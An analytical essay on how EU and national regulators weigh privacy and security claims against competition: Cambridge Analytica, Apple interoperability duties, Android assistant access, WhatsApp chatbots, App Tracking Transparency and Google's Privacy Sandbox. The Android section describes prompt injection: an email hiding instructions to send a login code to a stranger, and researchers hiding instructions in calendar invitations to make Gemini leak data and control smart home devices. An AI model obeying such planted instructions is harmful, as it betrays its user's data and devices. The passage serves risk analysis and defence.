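Facebook's permission design mattered more in the Cambridge Analytica case than its openness to outsiders, which usually gets the blame. If the quiz had been able to read only the profiles of people who installed it, the same developers would have obtained at most 270,000 profiles instead of more than 50 million, over 99 per cent fewer. Asking people directly also worked to some extent, since half of the paid participants refused until the app gave them false information, but their friends never had the chance to refuse. The Commons committee believes that full compliance with the FTC's earlier order would have prevented the scandal. That is likely, though Facebook could perhaps have met parts of the order with clearer warnings, which many people would have ignored.

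Facebook also failed to vet developers properly. Developers only had to tick a box accepting its rules, and software checked that an app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody read the policy. Kogan, a university researcher who had worked with Facebook before, would probably have passed an identity check, but he would have failed a review of what data his app needed. By Facebook's account, its reviewers rejected his request for wider access under the new rules in May 2014 because the quiz did not need the data. Their decision made no difference because old apps had a year of grace before the new rules applied to them. Favoured partners did not always get more scrutiny. In 2013 a Facebook employee admitted that the Royal Bank of Canada had received special access without signing the required agreement, and asked whether it should have.

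Facebook had no way to follow data once an app had taken it. According to the government's complaint, Facebook's 2018 investigation could not establish where most of the data had gone, so a deletion certificate gave little assurance. Audits of recipients, like those in the EU's Google order, would have given Facebook some chance of discovering the transfer to SCL, but it could not have audited millions of developers. This is the strongest argument against openness itself. In September 2019 Facebook said it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers, though many had only failed to answer its questions. Giving access to a large number of developers is dangerous when each can read the profiles of people who never agreed, though it is tolerable if each can read little.

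However, narrow permissions hinder competition. The new interface listed only those friends who already used the same app. If one in a hundred people has joined a new social network, a user with 200 friends will find about two of them on the list, and the friends they might want to invite will be missing. One partial solution was the "Hashed Friends API", which Facebook offered to Airbnb, the lodging site, in March 2015. Judging by its name, it supplied scrambled identifiers in place of friends' names. A rival could have used something similar to work out which of its users knew each other without reading anybody's birthday, photos or likes, though the identifiers, like other coded data, would have needed limits on use.

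## The security dispute over opening iOS and Android to rivals

Phone operating systems already have the narrow permissions that Facebook's platform lacked. Apple's iOS and Google's Android run each app in a sandbox, which prevents it from reading other apps' data. An app must get the user's permission through the system before it can use the microphone, the address book or the user's location. Both companies also check apps before offering them in their stores, and Apple uses both automated scans and human review.

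Some functions lie outside this scheme because the company keeps them for its own products. Until recently, only Apple's headphones and watches could pair with an iPhone when someone held them near it. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires a gatekeeper to give other companies' hardware and services free and effective access to the features its own products use, subject to the exception for integrity. The economic reason, according to Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, is that people generally carry one phone, so a company that cannot reach that phone cannot serve its owner.

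### The nine iPhone features

On 19 March 2025 the European Commission adopted two specification decisions on Apple. The first covers nine features that watches, headphones, televisions and other devices use to work with an iPhone. The Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) describes what Apple had reserved for itself, and its *Apple specification proceedings* gives the deadlines.

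| Feature | What Apple had kept for its own products | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Pictures, reply buttons and a choice of apps on a watch | 1 June 2026 |
| Background activity | A guarantee that a watch's link to the phone keeps running unseen | End of 2026 |
| Audio switching | Headphones that move by themselves to the device that needs them | 1 June 2026, one function a year later |
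| Direct Wi-Fi link | Fast transfers between two devices without a network | iOS 26, in autumn 2025 |
| File transfer | Full access to the functions behind AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Casting to a television | Full access to the functions behind AirPlay | End of 2026 |
| Near-field communication | Passing payment details to a ring or bracelet, and reading bank cards | End of 2025 |
| Pairing | Automatic pairing of a device held near the phone | 1 June 2026 |
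| Saved Wi-Fi networks | Names and passwords of networks the phone knows | End of 2025, extended on 1 June 2026 |

Rivals' access must work as well as Apple's own and must not require extra settings or steps from users. When Apple adds a function to one of these features for its own products, it must offer the function to others at the same time.

The second decision governs requests for anything else. Apple had received 88 requests by 31 August 2024, and Wolters Kluwer knew of no major feature that Apple had opened in response. Apple must now decide within 20 working days whether a request is eligible and present a plan within 40. Development may take 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity. A developer whose request Apple rejects can ask for an internal review and then for an independent conciliator. Apple must also notify the Commission of each rejection and justify it. This should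 make pretexts easier to spot, because Apple has to give its reason when it refuses, whereas Hilti was still gathering laboratory reports after it had lost.

### Apple's warnings and the Commission's answers

The Commission answers most of Apple's objections with the principle of equal treatment. In its December 2024 draft, it wrote that a protective measure is not strictly necessary if it demands more security than Apple requires or accepts for its own products. In *Security, Privacy and the European Commission's Proposed iOS Interoperability Requirements*, Brown (2025) calls this a helpful boundary, because if Apple has given a function to its own watch, it must already have dealt with the risks to its own satisfaction. Brown, a former professor of information security at Oxford, rated the draft's risks as low to medium and thought Apple could manage them with existing iOS controls. Meta,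 which wants access to the iOS functions, commissioned his report, but he also criticised a measure that would have favoured Meta.

For many people, notifications are the most sensitive of the nine features because they can contain private messages, bank alerts and login codes. MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products and Our Users'* reports Apple's complaint that other companies would receive them unencrypted. Under the decision, other makers' watches get the notifications that the Apple Watch already gets, and users can choose which apps' notifications to pass on. This answers the complaint well for users who trust the watchmaker, but less well for the people who write to them, because nobody asks those people, just as nobody asked the friends of those who took the Facebook quiz. A watchmaker could also send messages to its own servers, where the GDPR applies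 but Apple's technical controls do not.

Apple's objection about Wi-Fi was the strongest. The draft would have made Apple share the permanent hardware number of each router the phone had used, and public databases link such numbers to places. Brown agreed that a list of these numbers could reveal visits to an abortion clinic, a mosque or a domestic violence shelter. He suggested that Apple limit what it shares, for example to recent networks, as long as it applied the same limits to its own devices. For the first stage, the final decision requires Apple to share only each network's name, password and security settings, and whether the network broadcasts its name. Leaving out the router number helps, but network names can still reveal visits because many clinics and hotels name their networks after themselves. Since 1 June 2026 Apple has also had to share whatever other Wi-Fi information it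 gives its own devices, so it can withhold router numbers only if it withholds them from those devices too.

In file transfers, a malicious file could attack the software that opens it. iOS already isolates incoming messages in a component called BlastDoor, and Brown proposed similar protection for files from rival services. For direct Wi-Fi links, he preferred a public standard, Wi-Fi Aware, to Apple's private protocol, and the final decision requires Wi-Fi Aware. Researchers have found serious flaws in both protocols. A public standard lets more people look for flaws, but someone still has to fix them. One of the researchers who found the Wi-Fi Aware flaws in 2021 told Brown in 2025 that, as far as they knew, nobody had fixed them.

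Apple's broadest warning concerned rivals' requests beyond the nine features. *It's getting personal* (2024) reported that Meta had made 15, more than any other company. Apple argued that granting them all would let Meta read all of a user's messages and emails, scan their photos and log their passwords. Much of this had little to do with the Commission's measures, which covered only some of the technologies on Apple's list. Apple also does not have to give others data that it has chosen not to make available to its own services. However, Apple's software often handles data on the phone that the company never sees. Siri can read a message aloud without Apple learning what it says, but a rival assistant with the same access might upload it. Equal access can therefore have quite different effects on privacy, depending on where a rival processes the data.

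### Features that Apple withheld from Europeans

Apple has also withheld or delayed features in the EU. In June 2024 it said it would withhold three new features there because of the DMA, including its Apple Intelligence suite and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones in spring 2025, but that September Apple still listed iPhone Mirroring as unavailable, along with live translation through AirPods and some location features in Maps. Live translation arrived about three months after its launch elsewhere. Apple had said it needed time to make sure other companies could not access users' conversations.

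The delays show that Apple could solve some of the problems fairly quickly, and that it would rather leave out a feature than share it before it was ready, but they do not show whether the dangers were real. The Commission says nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from launching its products in the EU.

In late 2025 Apple went further and stopped iPhones from automatically copying saved Wi-Fi networks to Apple Watches. Since its own watch no longer received the list, Apple could comply with the principle of equal treatment without giving the list to rivals. The change also kept the location history private, though Apple might have avoided removing the function by sharing only recent networks, as Brown had suggested.

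### Rival app stores

The duty to allow rival app stores, in Article 6(4), raises a different security question from the duty in Article 6(7). An app from another store still runs in the sandbox and needs the same permissions, but the duty changes who checks it first. Since March 2024, people in the EU have been able to install other stores on iPhones, such as AltStore PAL and Epic's store. Apple still inspects every app distributed this way for malware and obvious fraud, a process it calls notarisation, but it no longer decides whether its content is acceptable.

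Public evidence of malware from these stores is scarce. When a pornography app became available through AltStore PAL in February 2025, Apple warned of harm to users, especially children, but its complaint was about the app's content, not malware. A better-documented malware case from the same month involved Apple's own store, where the security company Kaspersky found apps containing SparkCat, code that searched people's photos for the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

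This is weak evidence that rival stores are safe. Few people use them, so criminals have little reason to target them, and one of the first, Setapp Mobile, closed in early 2026. Android provides a larger sample because it has always allowed apps from outside Google's store. Google reported in 2025 that it had found more than 50 times as much malware in apps from internet sources as in its own store. Google has an interest in promoting its own store, however, and it compared that store with the whole internet, where often nobody checks an app before people download it. The figure is weak evidence about stores whose apps Apple inspects, but it is a good reason to keep notarisation.

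Other restrictions are harder to defend. Apple has asked some companies that want to open a store for a bank guarantee of €1 million. This requirement tests a company's finances rather than the safety of its apps, and it excludes small operators. ARTICLE 19 (2025), a human rights organisation, complained to the Commission that Apple's conditions for rival apps and stores are neither strictly necessary nor proportionate.

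### What the General Court left undecided

Apple challenged the interoperability duty before the Commission had specified what it required. In November 2023, Apple asked the General Court to annul its designation as a gatekeeper for iOS to the extent that this subjected it to Article 6(7). It argued that the provision was disproportionate and violated its right to property. At the hearing in October 2025, it added that connecting unvetted kinds of hardware could undermine users' security, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court*. The Commission's lawyer responded mostly by arguing about market power, telling the judges that "only Apple has the keys to that walled garden".

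The General Court dismissed all of Apple's actions on 8 July 2026 without ruling on the security dispute. The General Court (2026) explained that a company may challenge a general rule in an action against a decision only if the rule is the legal basis of that decision or has a direct legal connection with it. The Commission had designated Apple under Article 3 of the DMA, and Article 6(7) only sets out what a company must do once designated. Apple objected that it should not have to wait until the Commission accused it of a breach, but the judges held that its right to a court did not make the challenge admissible. Apple had two months and ten days from notification to appeal on points of law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *the General Court dismisses Apple’s actions regarding its designation as a gatekeeper* (2026).

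So no EU court has yet decided whether Article 6(7) respects Apple's rights, or how far the integrity exception protects users' data as well as the system. Apple's pending challenge to the Commission's specification measures, T-359/25, is a better opportunity to settle these questions. Those measures apply Article 6(7) directly, so by the court's reasoning Apple should be able to question the provision in that case. *How Apple’s attack on interoperability failed* (2026), by the Free Software Foundation Europe, confirms that the foundation, which supported the Commission in the first case, may intervene in the second. It also reports that developers still face delays and refusals when they ask Apple for access. That suggests the 2025 process has not yet worked as intended, though the foundation is a party to the dispute.

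### Android assistants that act inside other apps

On the day it ordered Google to share search data, the European Commission specified how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants. The Commission says that about 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices, and that Google's assistant Gemini has almost exclusive use of many key functions. The decision opens 11 features, which concern how a user starts an assistant, what it can know about the user's situation, what it can do in other apps, and how much of the phone's computing power it may use.

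One of the 11 features is voice activation. A phone can respond to "Hey Google" with its screen off because a chip listens continuously for that phrase. The next major version of Android must let other assistants use their own wake words, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, and a year later several assistants must be able to listen at once. Any assistant may sometimes mistake conversation for its wake word and start recording, so a phone with three assistants listening will probably make more accidental recordings than a phone with one. Users can limit this familiar privacy problem by choosing fewer assistants.

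Letting assistants act inside other apps is riskier. Android offers two ways to do this. In the first, an app's developer lists the specific actions an assistant may request, such as sending a message or creating a note. In the second, screen automation, the assistant opens the app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would. It could read a shopping list in one app and order the items in another. Screen automation potentially lets the assistant do anything in the app that the user could do.

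A faulty headset can leak sound or stop working, whereas an AI assistant that acts for its user may read emails and make payments. To act across apps, the assistant has to carry information from one app's sandbox into another, which sandboxes are designed to prevent. Current models also cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from text written by somebody else. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the assistant will read. For example, an email might tell the assistant to find the latest login code and send it to a stranger. When the user asks for a summary of the day's emails, the assistant may obey that instruction, using the permissions to read and send messages that the user granted it.

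Google's assistant has the same weakness. In 2025 the security researcher Ben Nassi and colleagues hid instructions in calendar invitations and made Gemini leak information and operate smart home devices. Google said it had added defences. Keeping rivals out therefore did not protect Android users from this kind of attack, but it meant they depended on the defences of a single company with a large security team. Opening the features lets in developers with fewer resources. Users cannot easily tell which assistants resist manipulation, so their consent, on which the Commission relies heavily, is a weak safeguard.

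The Commission accepted part of this argument. For five sensitive features, including screen automation and central access to data that apps store on the phone, Google may limit access to assistants that meet objective standards of privacy, security and integrity. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and Google may not add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and start accepting applications on 1 May. According to another commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, this lets Google "keep one of its gates for a bit longer".

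Certification is the right kind of safeguard because it targets careless suppliers. However, each assessment must finish within four weeks, which is long enough to check a company's identity and data handling but leaves little time to test resistance to prompt injection. A company can also replace the model behind its assistant the day after it passes. The terms should therefore require new tests after major changes and allow assistants to be suspended quickly. They should also apply to Gemini, since otherwise Google could set a standard that its own product does not meet.

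Although the order does not bind Apple, Apple (2026) also opposed the draft, citing its significant interest as a developer of operating systems. It accused the Commission of several legal errors, including extending interoperability to uses that a gatekeeper does not pursue with its own services. Apple's concern is understandable because Meta has already requested access to App Intents, the iPhone framework through which apps offer actions to Siri. Brown assessed the risks as low to medium for watches and headphones, but warned that future requests might involve more dangerous access.

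The court action Google announced in September 2026 concerned the search-data order. A challenge to the Android decision would not automatically suspend it either, and Google would struggle to show urgency because the main duties do not take effect until 2027.

### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

Companies that cannot get deep access to a phone can still reach its owner through a messaging app. OpenAI and others offered chatbots inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms for business customers to bar general-purpose chatbots from the interface that businesses use to send messages, starting on 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. Meta said the chatbots strained systems it had built for other purposes.

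Regulators treated this as a possible abuse of dominance. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated. The Commission, which covers the rest of the European Economic Area, told Meta in February 2026 that it also intended to impose interim measures. In March, Meta said it would admit rival chatbots in Europe for 12 months for a fee. The dispute then moved from access to price, because a per-message fee that suits a shop sending delivery notices can be too expensive for a chatbot that sends many replies.

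Meta's technical reason resembles the one that *Android Auto* allows, but that ruling concerned a missing template, while these chatbots were already running. Meta can also usually manage extra traffic with usage limits or a reasonable charge. Privacy is a better reason for caution, since users' conversations go to another company. But users choose to write to that company, and Meta does not have to open anyone else's chats.

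### The CrowdStrike outage

Critics of these orders often cite the outage of 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The update led Falcon to read a 21st value from a list that contained 20, and because Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error brought down the whole machine.

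A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that an understanding with the European Commission prevented the company from closing off Windows the way Apple closes off its system. In December 2009, at the end of a dispute over interoperability and web browsers, Microsoft had promised to document the Windows interfaces its own security products use and make them available to other companies' security products. On this account, a competition remedy caused the outage, or at least kept Microsoft from preventing it.

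The text of the promise does not support this, because it requires equal access without specifying the kernel. Microsoft could have moved its own security software out of the kernel, built a safer interface and given everyone the same access. Apple made a similar change on the Mac from 2019, moving security companies from the kernel to an interface outside it. The Commission said that Microsoft had never raised a security concern about the arrangement, before or after the outage. As with Hilti's silence about the rival nails, that makes the warning less credible.

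Microsoft's explanation has some basis, however. When it restricted changes to the kernel in a new version of Windows in 2006, the security companies Symantec and McAfee protested, and Microsoft agreed to provide new interfaces. Security companies value kernel access because it helps them detect malware early and makes their software harder to disable. Microsoft could therefore expect more protests if it shut them out, and it would have had to redesign its own products first. The promise made a safer system harder to introduce but did not forbid it. Microsoft has since begun the work, and in June 2025 it announced a preview of a Windows platform on which security software can run outside the kernel.

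The promise also left Microsoft free to impose the same precautions on everyone with kernel access. CrowdStrike had sent its update to customers worldwide at once, and it later adopted staged releases, in which a small group of computers receives each update first. Microsoft could have required staged releases from every security company, including itself, as a condition of that access.

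## Privacy changes by Apple and Google challenged as anticompetitive

Apple and Google have also tightened privacy on their own initiative, and rivals complained that the changes removed something they needed to compete. Apple added a permission prompt to the iPhone, and Google planned to remove a tracking tool from Chrome, the most widely used browser. Competition authorities had to decide whether to interfere with a protection that each company wanted to give its users.

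### How advertisers recognise a phone

Every iPhone has an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA), a string of letters and digits that apps can read if Apple's system lets them. If someone looks at running shoes in a shopping app, the app can report this to an advertising network along with the phone's IDFA. When the same person later opens a weather app, it sends the network the same IDFA with its request for an advertisement, so the network can recognise the phone and show the shoes. If the person then buys them, the shop reports the sale with the IDFA, and the network can tell its client that the advertisement worked.

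The identifier links what a person does in unrelated apps without anyone in this chain needing the person's name, just as the numbers in AOL's search log linked each user's searches. Companies that trade in personal data can buy the linked records.

Until 2021, apps could read the IDFA unless the user had blocked access in the settings. On 26 April 2021 Apple reversed the default with App Tracking Transparency (ATT), which arrived in iOS 14.5. To get the IDFA, an app now had to show a pop-up asking whether it could "track your activity across other companies' apps and websites", as quoted in AppleMagazine's *Apple Accused of Misleading Users Over App Tracking Transparency*. The choices were "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track". Unless the user chose "Allow", the app received a row of zeros instead of the IDFA. EPIC's *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users* explains that users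 could also switch off all such requests at once.

Apple also sells advertising, mainly in its App Store, and targets its ads based on what people do in Apple's own services. Because it does not use the IDFA or combine data from different companies, it does not track anybody under its own definition and does not have to show the ATT prompt. At first Apple did not ask people's permission to use their activity for ads, and the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined it for that. Since iOS 15, released later in 2021, it has used a separate "Personalized Ads" prompt.

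PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) lists the differences between the two prompts that the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, objected to. Other companies' apps had to show a warning hand and the word "tracking", while Apple's prompt referred to "personalised advertising". The answers were in a different order, and other companies had only one or two sentences to make their case.

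### What changed for users, advertisers and app makers

According to *Explaining App Tracking Transparency* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers could track 72.6 per cent of American iPhone users before ATT and 17.9 per cent afterwards, a fall of about three quarters. The starting figure was below 100 per cent because some people had already opted out of tracking through the old setting.

Estimates of how many people agree to tracking vary. PPC Land gives 11 to 15 per cent soon after the launch, while the measurement company Adjust reported an average of 38 per cent for the first three months of 2026, up three percentage points from a year earlier. Some of the gap probably comes from counting different people, since the rate is higher among users who saw a prompt than among all users, many of whom have turned requests off and never see one. App makers have also learned to choose a good moment to ask.

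The losses to business are harder to estimate. Meta told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would cost it about $10 billion in revenue that year. The German advertising association ZAW (2026), one of the complainants in Germany, claims that revenue fell by as much as 80 per cent at some publishers. Both had reasons to stress the damage, and ZAW's figure describes the worst cases. Still, the changes clearly reduced advertising revenue, since advertisers pay less for viewers they know nothing about.

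Apple often takes a commission when users pay for an app or subscription but usually gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it stood to gain if ATT pushed developers to charge users instead of relying on advertising. Reinhold Kesler tested part of this effect in a four-year study that compared apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, where ATT did not apply. According to PPC Land, ATT raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points, or about seven apps in 10,000. The increase is negligible, but it leaves out apps that stayed free to download and sold subscriptions.

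Some tracking continued after people refused. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 apps from the British App Store from before and after the change. Apple's system stopped apps from reading the IDFA without permission, but many apps still collected details such as the phone's model, settings and network, which together can single out a device. The paper found nine apps that broke Apple's rules by obtaining a shared identifier computed on a company's servers. It also noted that Apple's definition of tracking exempted a company's use of data from its own apps.

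The study shows that tracking without the IDFA was possible and sometimes happened, but it does not show how often companies used the remaining details to follow people. A European consumer organisation has since complained that the prompt makes users think refusing blocks all tracking across apps, AppleMagazine reports. The complaint has some basis, because Apple can block access to the identifier technically but has to rely on its rules and app reviews to stop the other methods. However, the label "Ask App Not to Track" did accurately describe a request that an app might ignore.

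### What France, Italy and Germany objected to

None of the three authorities objected to Apple protecting privacy.

| | France, March 2025 | Italy, December 2025 | Germany, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Legitimate | Not the problem | Legitimate, even above the legal minimum |
| Means | Neither necessary nor proportionate | Disproportionate because users had to consent twice | Needlessly overlapping requests |
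| Unequal treatment | Faulted | In the background | The main concern |
| Result | Fine of €150 million | Fine of €98.6 million | Binding commitments, with no fine and no finding of abuse |

The central fault in France and Italy was that Apple's prompt made users answer twice about much the same thing. European privacy law already requires most apps to get consent before using personal data for advertising, and publishers do so through their own pop-ups. Apple's prompt did not meet the legal requirements for that consent, so it could not replace those pop-ups.

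According to *Targeted advertising*, the French competition authority's account of its decision, a user who refused tracking had to refuse only once, but a user who agreed had to confirm it. If 60 per cent of users accept a publisher's request and half of those then accept Apple's, for example, the publisher has consent from 30 per cent. Apple asked users only once about its own advertising. The authority thought the burden fell hardest on small publishers, which depend on data collected by others. One witness company said that Meta and Google, by contrast, have enough data of their own to manage without the IDFA.

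Apple's privacy defence failed in France because a less restrictive measure was available. The CNIL told the competition authority that, with a few changes, Apple's prompt could also have collected the consent required by law without weakening the protection. The fine covered April 2021 to July 2023. The authority did not order Apple to redesign the prompt, as Apple stressed in a statement quoted in *France's antitrust authority fines Apple €150M*. Apple has appealed. In April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations that had complained, but it had not yet ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

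The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reasoned similarly. It found that Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step, which would have protected users equally well. *Italian competition authority fines big tech €98.6 million for exploitative abuse*, by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, describes the case as one of exploitative abuse, in which a dominant firm imposes unfair terms on those who depend on it. It also mentions that Apple held its own services to a looser standard, which favoured its advertising business. But the authority's published reasons are based on the burden for developers, and the terms would have been unfair to them even if Apple had sold no advertising. Apple said it would appeal (TechCentral.ie, *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*, 2025).

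The German case focused more on unequal treatment, partly because section 19a of the German competition act lets the Bundeskartellamt forbid certain very powerful companies to favour their own products. In its preliminary view, Apple's wording and design nudged people to refuse consent to other companies and give it to Apple. Its president, Andreas Mundt, accepted that Apple may demand more privacy than the law does, provided that it does not treat its own services better than competitors'. The announcement, *Apple ändert Regeln für personalisierte Werbung in Apps*, records the complainants' argument that a company with Apple's power may not add any rules to the law if they restrict other businesses. The Bundeskartellamt was right to reject this, because otherwise a dominant platform could never protect its users beyond what the law requires.

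Apple denied any breach but offered commitments, which the Bundeskartellamt made binding on 17 August 2026. Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking" from its prompt. Publishers may write up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and may combine Apple's prompt with the request that privacy law requires if the combined prompt satisfies that law. They may also keep the two separate and have Apple's prompt mention that the user has already agreed to the legally required request. In that case, they may not show Apple's prompt to a user who has refused that request. A trustee will monitor Apple for seven years.

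Apple had four months from service of the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026. In September it told developers that the new prompt would come with iOS 27.2 and would be the only version allowed in Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Romania, according to *5 EU countries lose Apple's standard tracking prompt for a redesigned one* (Rijo, 2026). Developers in other EU countries may choose it. The new prompt replaces "Ask App Not to Track" with "Reject". Apps across the EU may ask again a year after the user's last answer.

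*Apple must amend ATTF rules* (2026), from the complainant ZAW, calls the outcome a major success but says the commitments fall short. It also treats the case as having established an infringement, which it legally did not. This matters for anyone who wants damages, because a German court has to accept a competition authority's final finding of abuse, but a publisher that relies on commitments has to prove the abuse on its own. Apple's system for measuring the effect of its own advertisements also still runs without a prompt. According to AppleInsider's *App Tracking Transparency under the gun by German antitrust investigators*, Apple's reason is that the system does not track people across apps.

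Privacy advocates had feared a much worse result. EPIC accused European competition authorities of threatening to roll back one of the few effective limits on mobile tracking, and in October 2025 Apple warned that lobbying might force it to withdraw ATT in Europe, according to MacRumors' *Apple Warns App Tracking Transparency Could Be Disabled in Europe* (2025). ATT has survived, and "Reject" is clearer than the old label. The other changes are less obviously good for users. "Link your app activity" is more exact than "track" but gives less of a warning. Few people will read a text of 4,000 characters, or more than 600 words, on a phone, and asking every year gives publishers repeated chances to pressure users who refused into changing their minds. Dachwitz, writing for the German digital-rights outlet Netzpolitik in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen* (2026), expects longer and more complicated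 requests.

Mundt said his aim was to give users a free and informed choice, not to raise consent rates. Consent may well rise anyway, because the old design discouraged it, but that alone would not prove that users are worse off. It would be more worrying if many people agreed under the new prompt and later turned the permission off, because that would suggest they had not understood the question.

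### Google's plan to replace the cookie

Third-party cookies are the web's version of the advertising identifier. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. When a news site carries advertisements from an outside network, the network can also store a cookie, containing an identifying number. The browser returns that number whenever the person visits another site that uses the network, so the network gradually learns which sites the person reads. The cookie is called third-party because it belongs to the network rather than to either site.

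Safari, Firefox and Brave block most third-party cookies by default. Google launched its Privacy Sandbox project in August 2019 and announced in January 2020 that Chrome would stop supporting these cookies within two years. New browser functions would take over their role in advertising. According to *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026), these functions were designed to keep sensitive data and calculations in the browser, which would send out only limited or deliberately blurred results.

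Topics was the tool for interest-based advertising. Chrome sorted the websites a person visited into several hundred categories, such as fitness or travel, from which Google had removed sensitive subjects. When an advertising company requested a person's interests, Chrome returned up to three, one for each of the previous three weeks, and sometimes substituted a random one. The company could learn that a person was interested in travel but not which pages they had read.

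Protected Audience handled advertisements for things people had already looked at. A shoe shop could ask the browser to put a visitor into an "interest group". When that person later opened a news site, the browser itself ran an auction among its stored groups, using bidding rules supplied by the advertisers, and showed the winning advertisement. The shop could reach its former visitor without any company compiling a list of the sites that person had visited in between.

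The protection was weaker than this description suggests. A single topic reveals little, but a site that requests topics every week collects a growing set, and researchers cited by Grib and colleagues showed that such sets could help to re-identify people or link their visits to different sites. Others found ways to extract identifying information from the in-browser auctions. Google did not release a synthetic dataset for testing Topics until two years after it had shipped the tool to Chrome users, according to *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026). Outside researchers therefore struggled to check Google's privacy claims during those two years, when the tool was already in use.

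### The British commitments and the tests

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. It worried that rivals would lose the ability to track people across websites, while Google kept the data it collected from people's use of Search, YouTube and its other services. Google would also design the replacement tools for a market in which it was the largest competitor.

In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google, intended to last six years. Google agreed not to remove third-party cookies until the competition concerns were resolved, and to wait at least 60 days before removing them, during which the CMA could act. It promised not to design the tools to favour its own advertising business, and not to use people's Chrome browsing histories to target advertisements after the cookies were removed. It also agreed to publish test results, consult the industry and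 accept a monitoring trustee. The British privacy regulator, the ICO, would advise the CMA.

In January 2024, Google blocked third-party cookies for one per cent of Chrome users so that companies could compare them with other users. Google's own results, published that July, showed that advertising revenue for sites selling space through Google Ad Manager fell by 34 per cent with neither cookies nor the new tools, and by 20 per cent with the tools but no cookies. For AdSense, which smaller sites tend to use, the falls were 21 and 18 per cent. Criteo, a French advertising company that had built its business on third-party cookies, estimated that publishers would lose about 60 per cent of their Chrome revenue on average if Google removed cookies without first improving the tools.

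Each company had an interest in its result. The losses would probably have been smaller with full adoption, because few advertisers would rebuild their systems for one per cent of users when cookies still worked for the rest. But even by Google's figures, the tools recovered less than half of the lost revenue on Ad Manager and only a seventh on AdSense.

Google postponed the removal several times before abandoning the plan in July 2024. It proposed to let users choose through a new prompt instead, but dropped the prompt in April 2025. Because Google now intended to keep the cookies, the CMA concluded that its competition concerns no longer applied and released Google from the commitments in October 2025. On 17 October, Google announced that it would retire most of the tools, including Topics and Protected Audience. They were due to be removed from Chrome in the summer of 2026.

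Few companies had come to depend on Google's tools. Beugin and colleagues tracked the tools over their whole life, using archived crawls of the 100,000 most popular sites and Chrome's usage statistics, and found that use had stopped growing by the third quarter of 2024. Grib and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites every week for six months and found that only a handful of companies used most of the tools and that use was falling before Google gave up. The exception was a type of cookie that works only on the site where the browser received it, which half of the sites had adopted. Three-quarters still used ordinary third-party cookies.

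### Telling a privacy gain from self-preference

As with warnings of danger, a company's conduct is a better guide than its motive in judging a privacy change. Its conduct can be compared with what a company that cared as much about privacy but sold no advertising would do. That company would restrict its own use of data as strictly as other companies' use whenever the intrusion was similar. It would have no reason to keep a design that hurt other companies if a less harmful one protected users equally well. It would also accept a privacy rule that cost it money.

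Apple and Google both treat combining data from different companies as tracking, but not combining data from different services of the same company. Users have some reason to care about the difference, since someone who uses Apple's App Store expects Apple to know about it and may never have heard of a data broker. But the distinction favours large companies. A company with a browser, a video service and a map can learn more from its own services than a small publisher can learn by exchanging data with ten partners, yet only the small publisher must ask users for permission.

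Apple's basic rule is justified on privacy grounds. It stopped apps from tracking people by default, the measured drop in tracking is large, and a phone maker with no advertising business could well have imposed the same requirement. The design of the prompts is not justified, because protecting privacy did not require a warning hand for other companies and friendlier language for Apple. Nor is the double request, given the CNIL's view that one prompt could have served both purposes. Separating the rule from the prompts allowed the authorities to criticise how Apple asked for permission without removing the requirement to ask.

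Google's plan is harder to judge because it never took full effect. Removing third-party cookies would have improved privacy, as it did in browsers that had already removed them, and Google would have lost its own cookies on other companies' sites too. But Google would have kept data from its signed-in users, while rivals depended on tools that Google wrote, tested and could change. Grib and colleagues cite research showing that Google's own domains started the vast majority of Protected Audience auctions, although few others had joined by then. The commitments addressed much of this risk by limiting how Google could use its data and design the tools. We don't know whether they would have been enough, because nobody saw the tools working in a market without third-party cookies.

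### Who gained when the Sandbox ended

Rival advertising companies and many publishers can claim to have won. They kept a technology that worked, and publishers avoided a revenue loss that Google itself estimated at about a fifth. The Movement for an Open Web, a group of businesses that had complained to the CMA, treated Google's retreat as a defeat for its attempt to enclose the web.

But it is not clear that Google lost. It uses third-party cookies on many sites, so it too avoided the fall in revenue, and it kept its data on signed-in users. It is also no longer bound by commitments that would have lasted until 2028. Rivals are again competing with a company that has more data than they do and no British trustee monitoring how it designs advertising tools in Chrome.

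The case that users gained is the weakest. The ICO said it was disappointed when Google abandoned its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. Some privacy campaigners did not regret the loss of Google's replacement tools, and EFF had advised people to switch off one of them, Topics, because it made the browser profile them for advertisers. Those campaigners wanted Chrome to drop the cookies without replacing them, as Safari did, but the cookies stayed.

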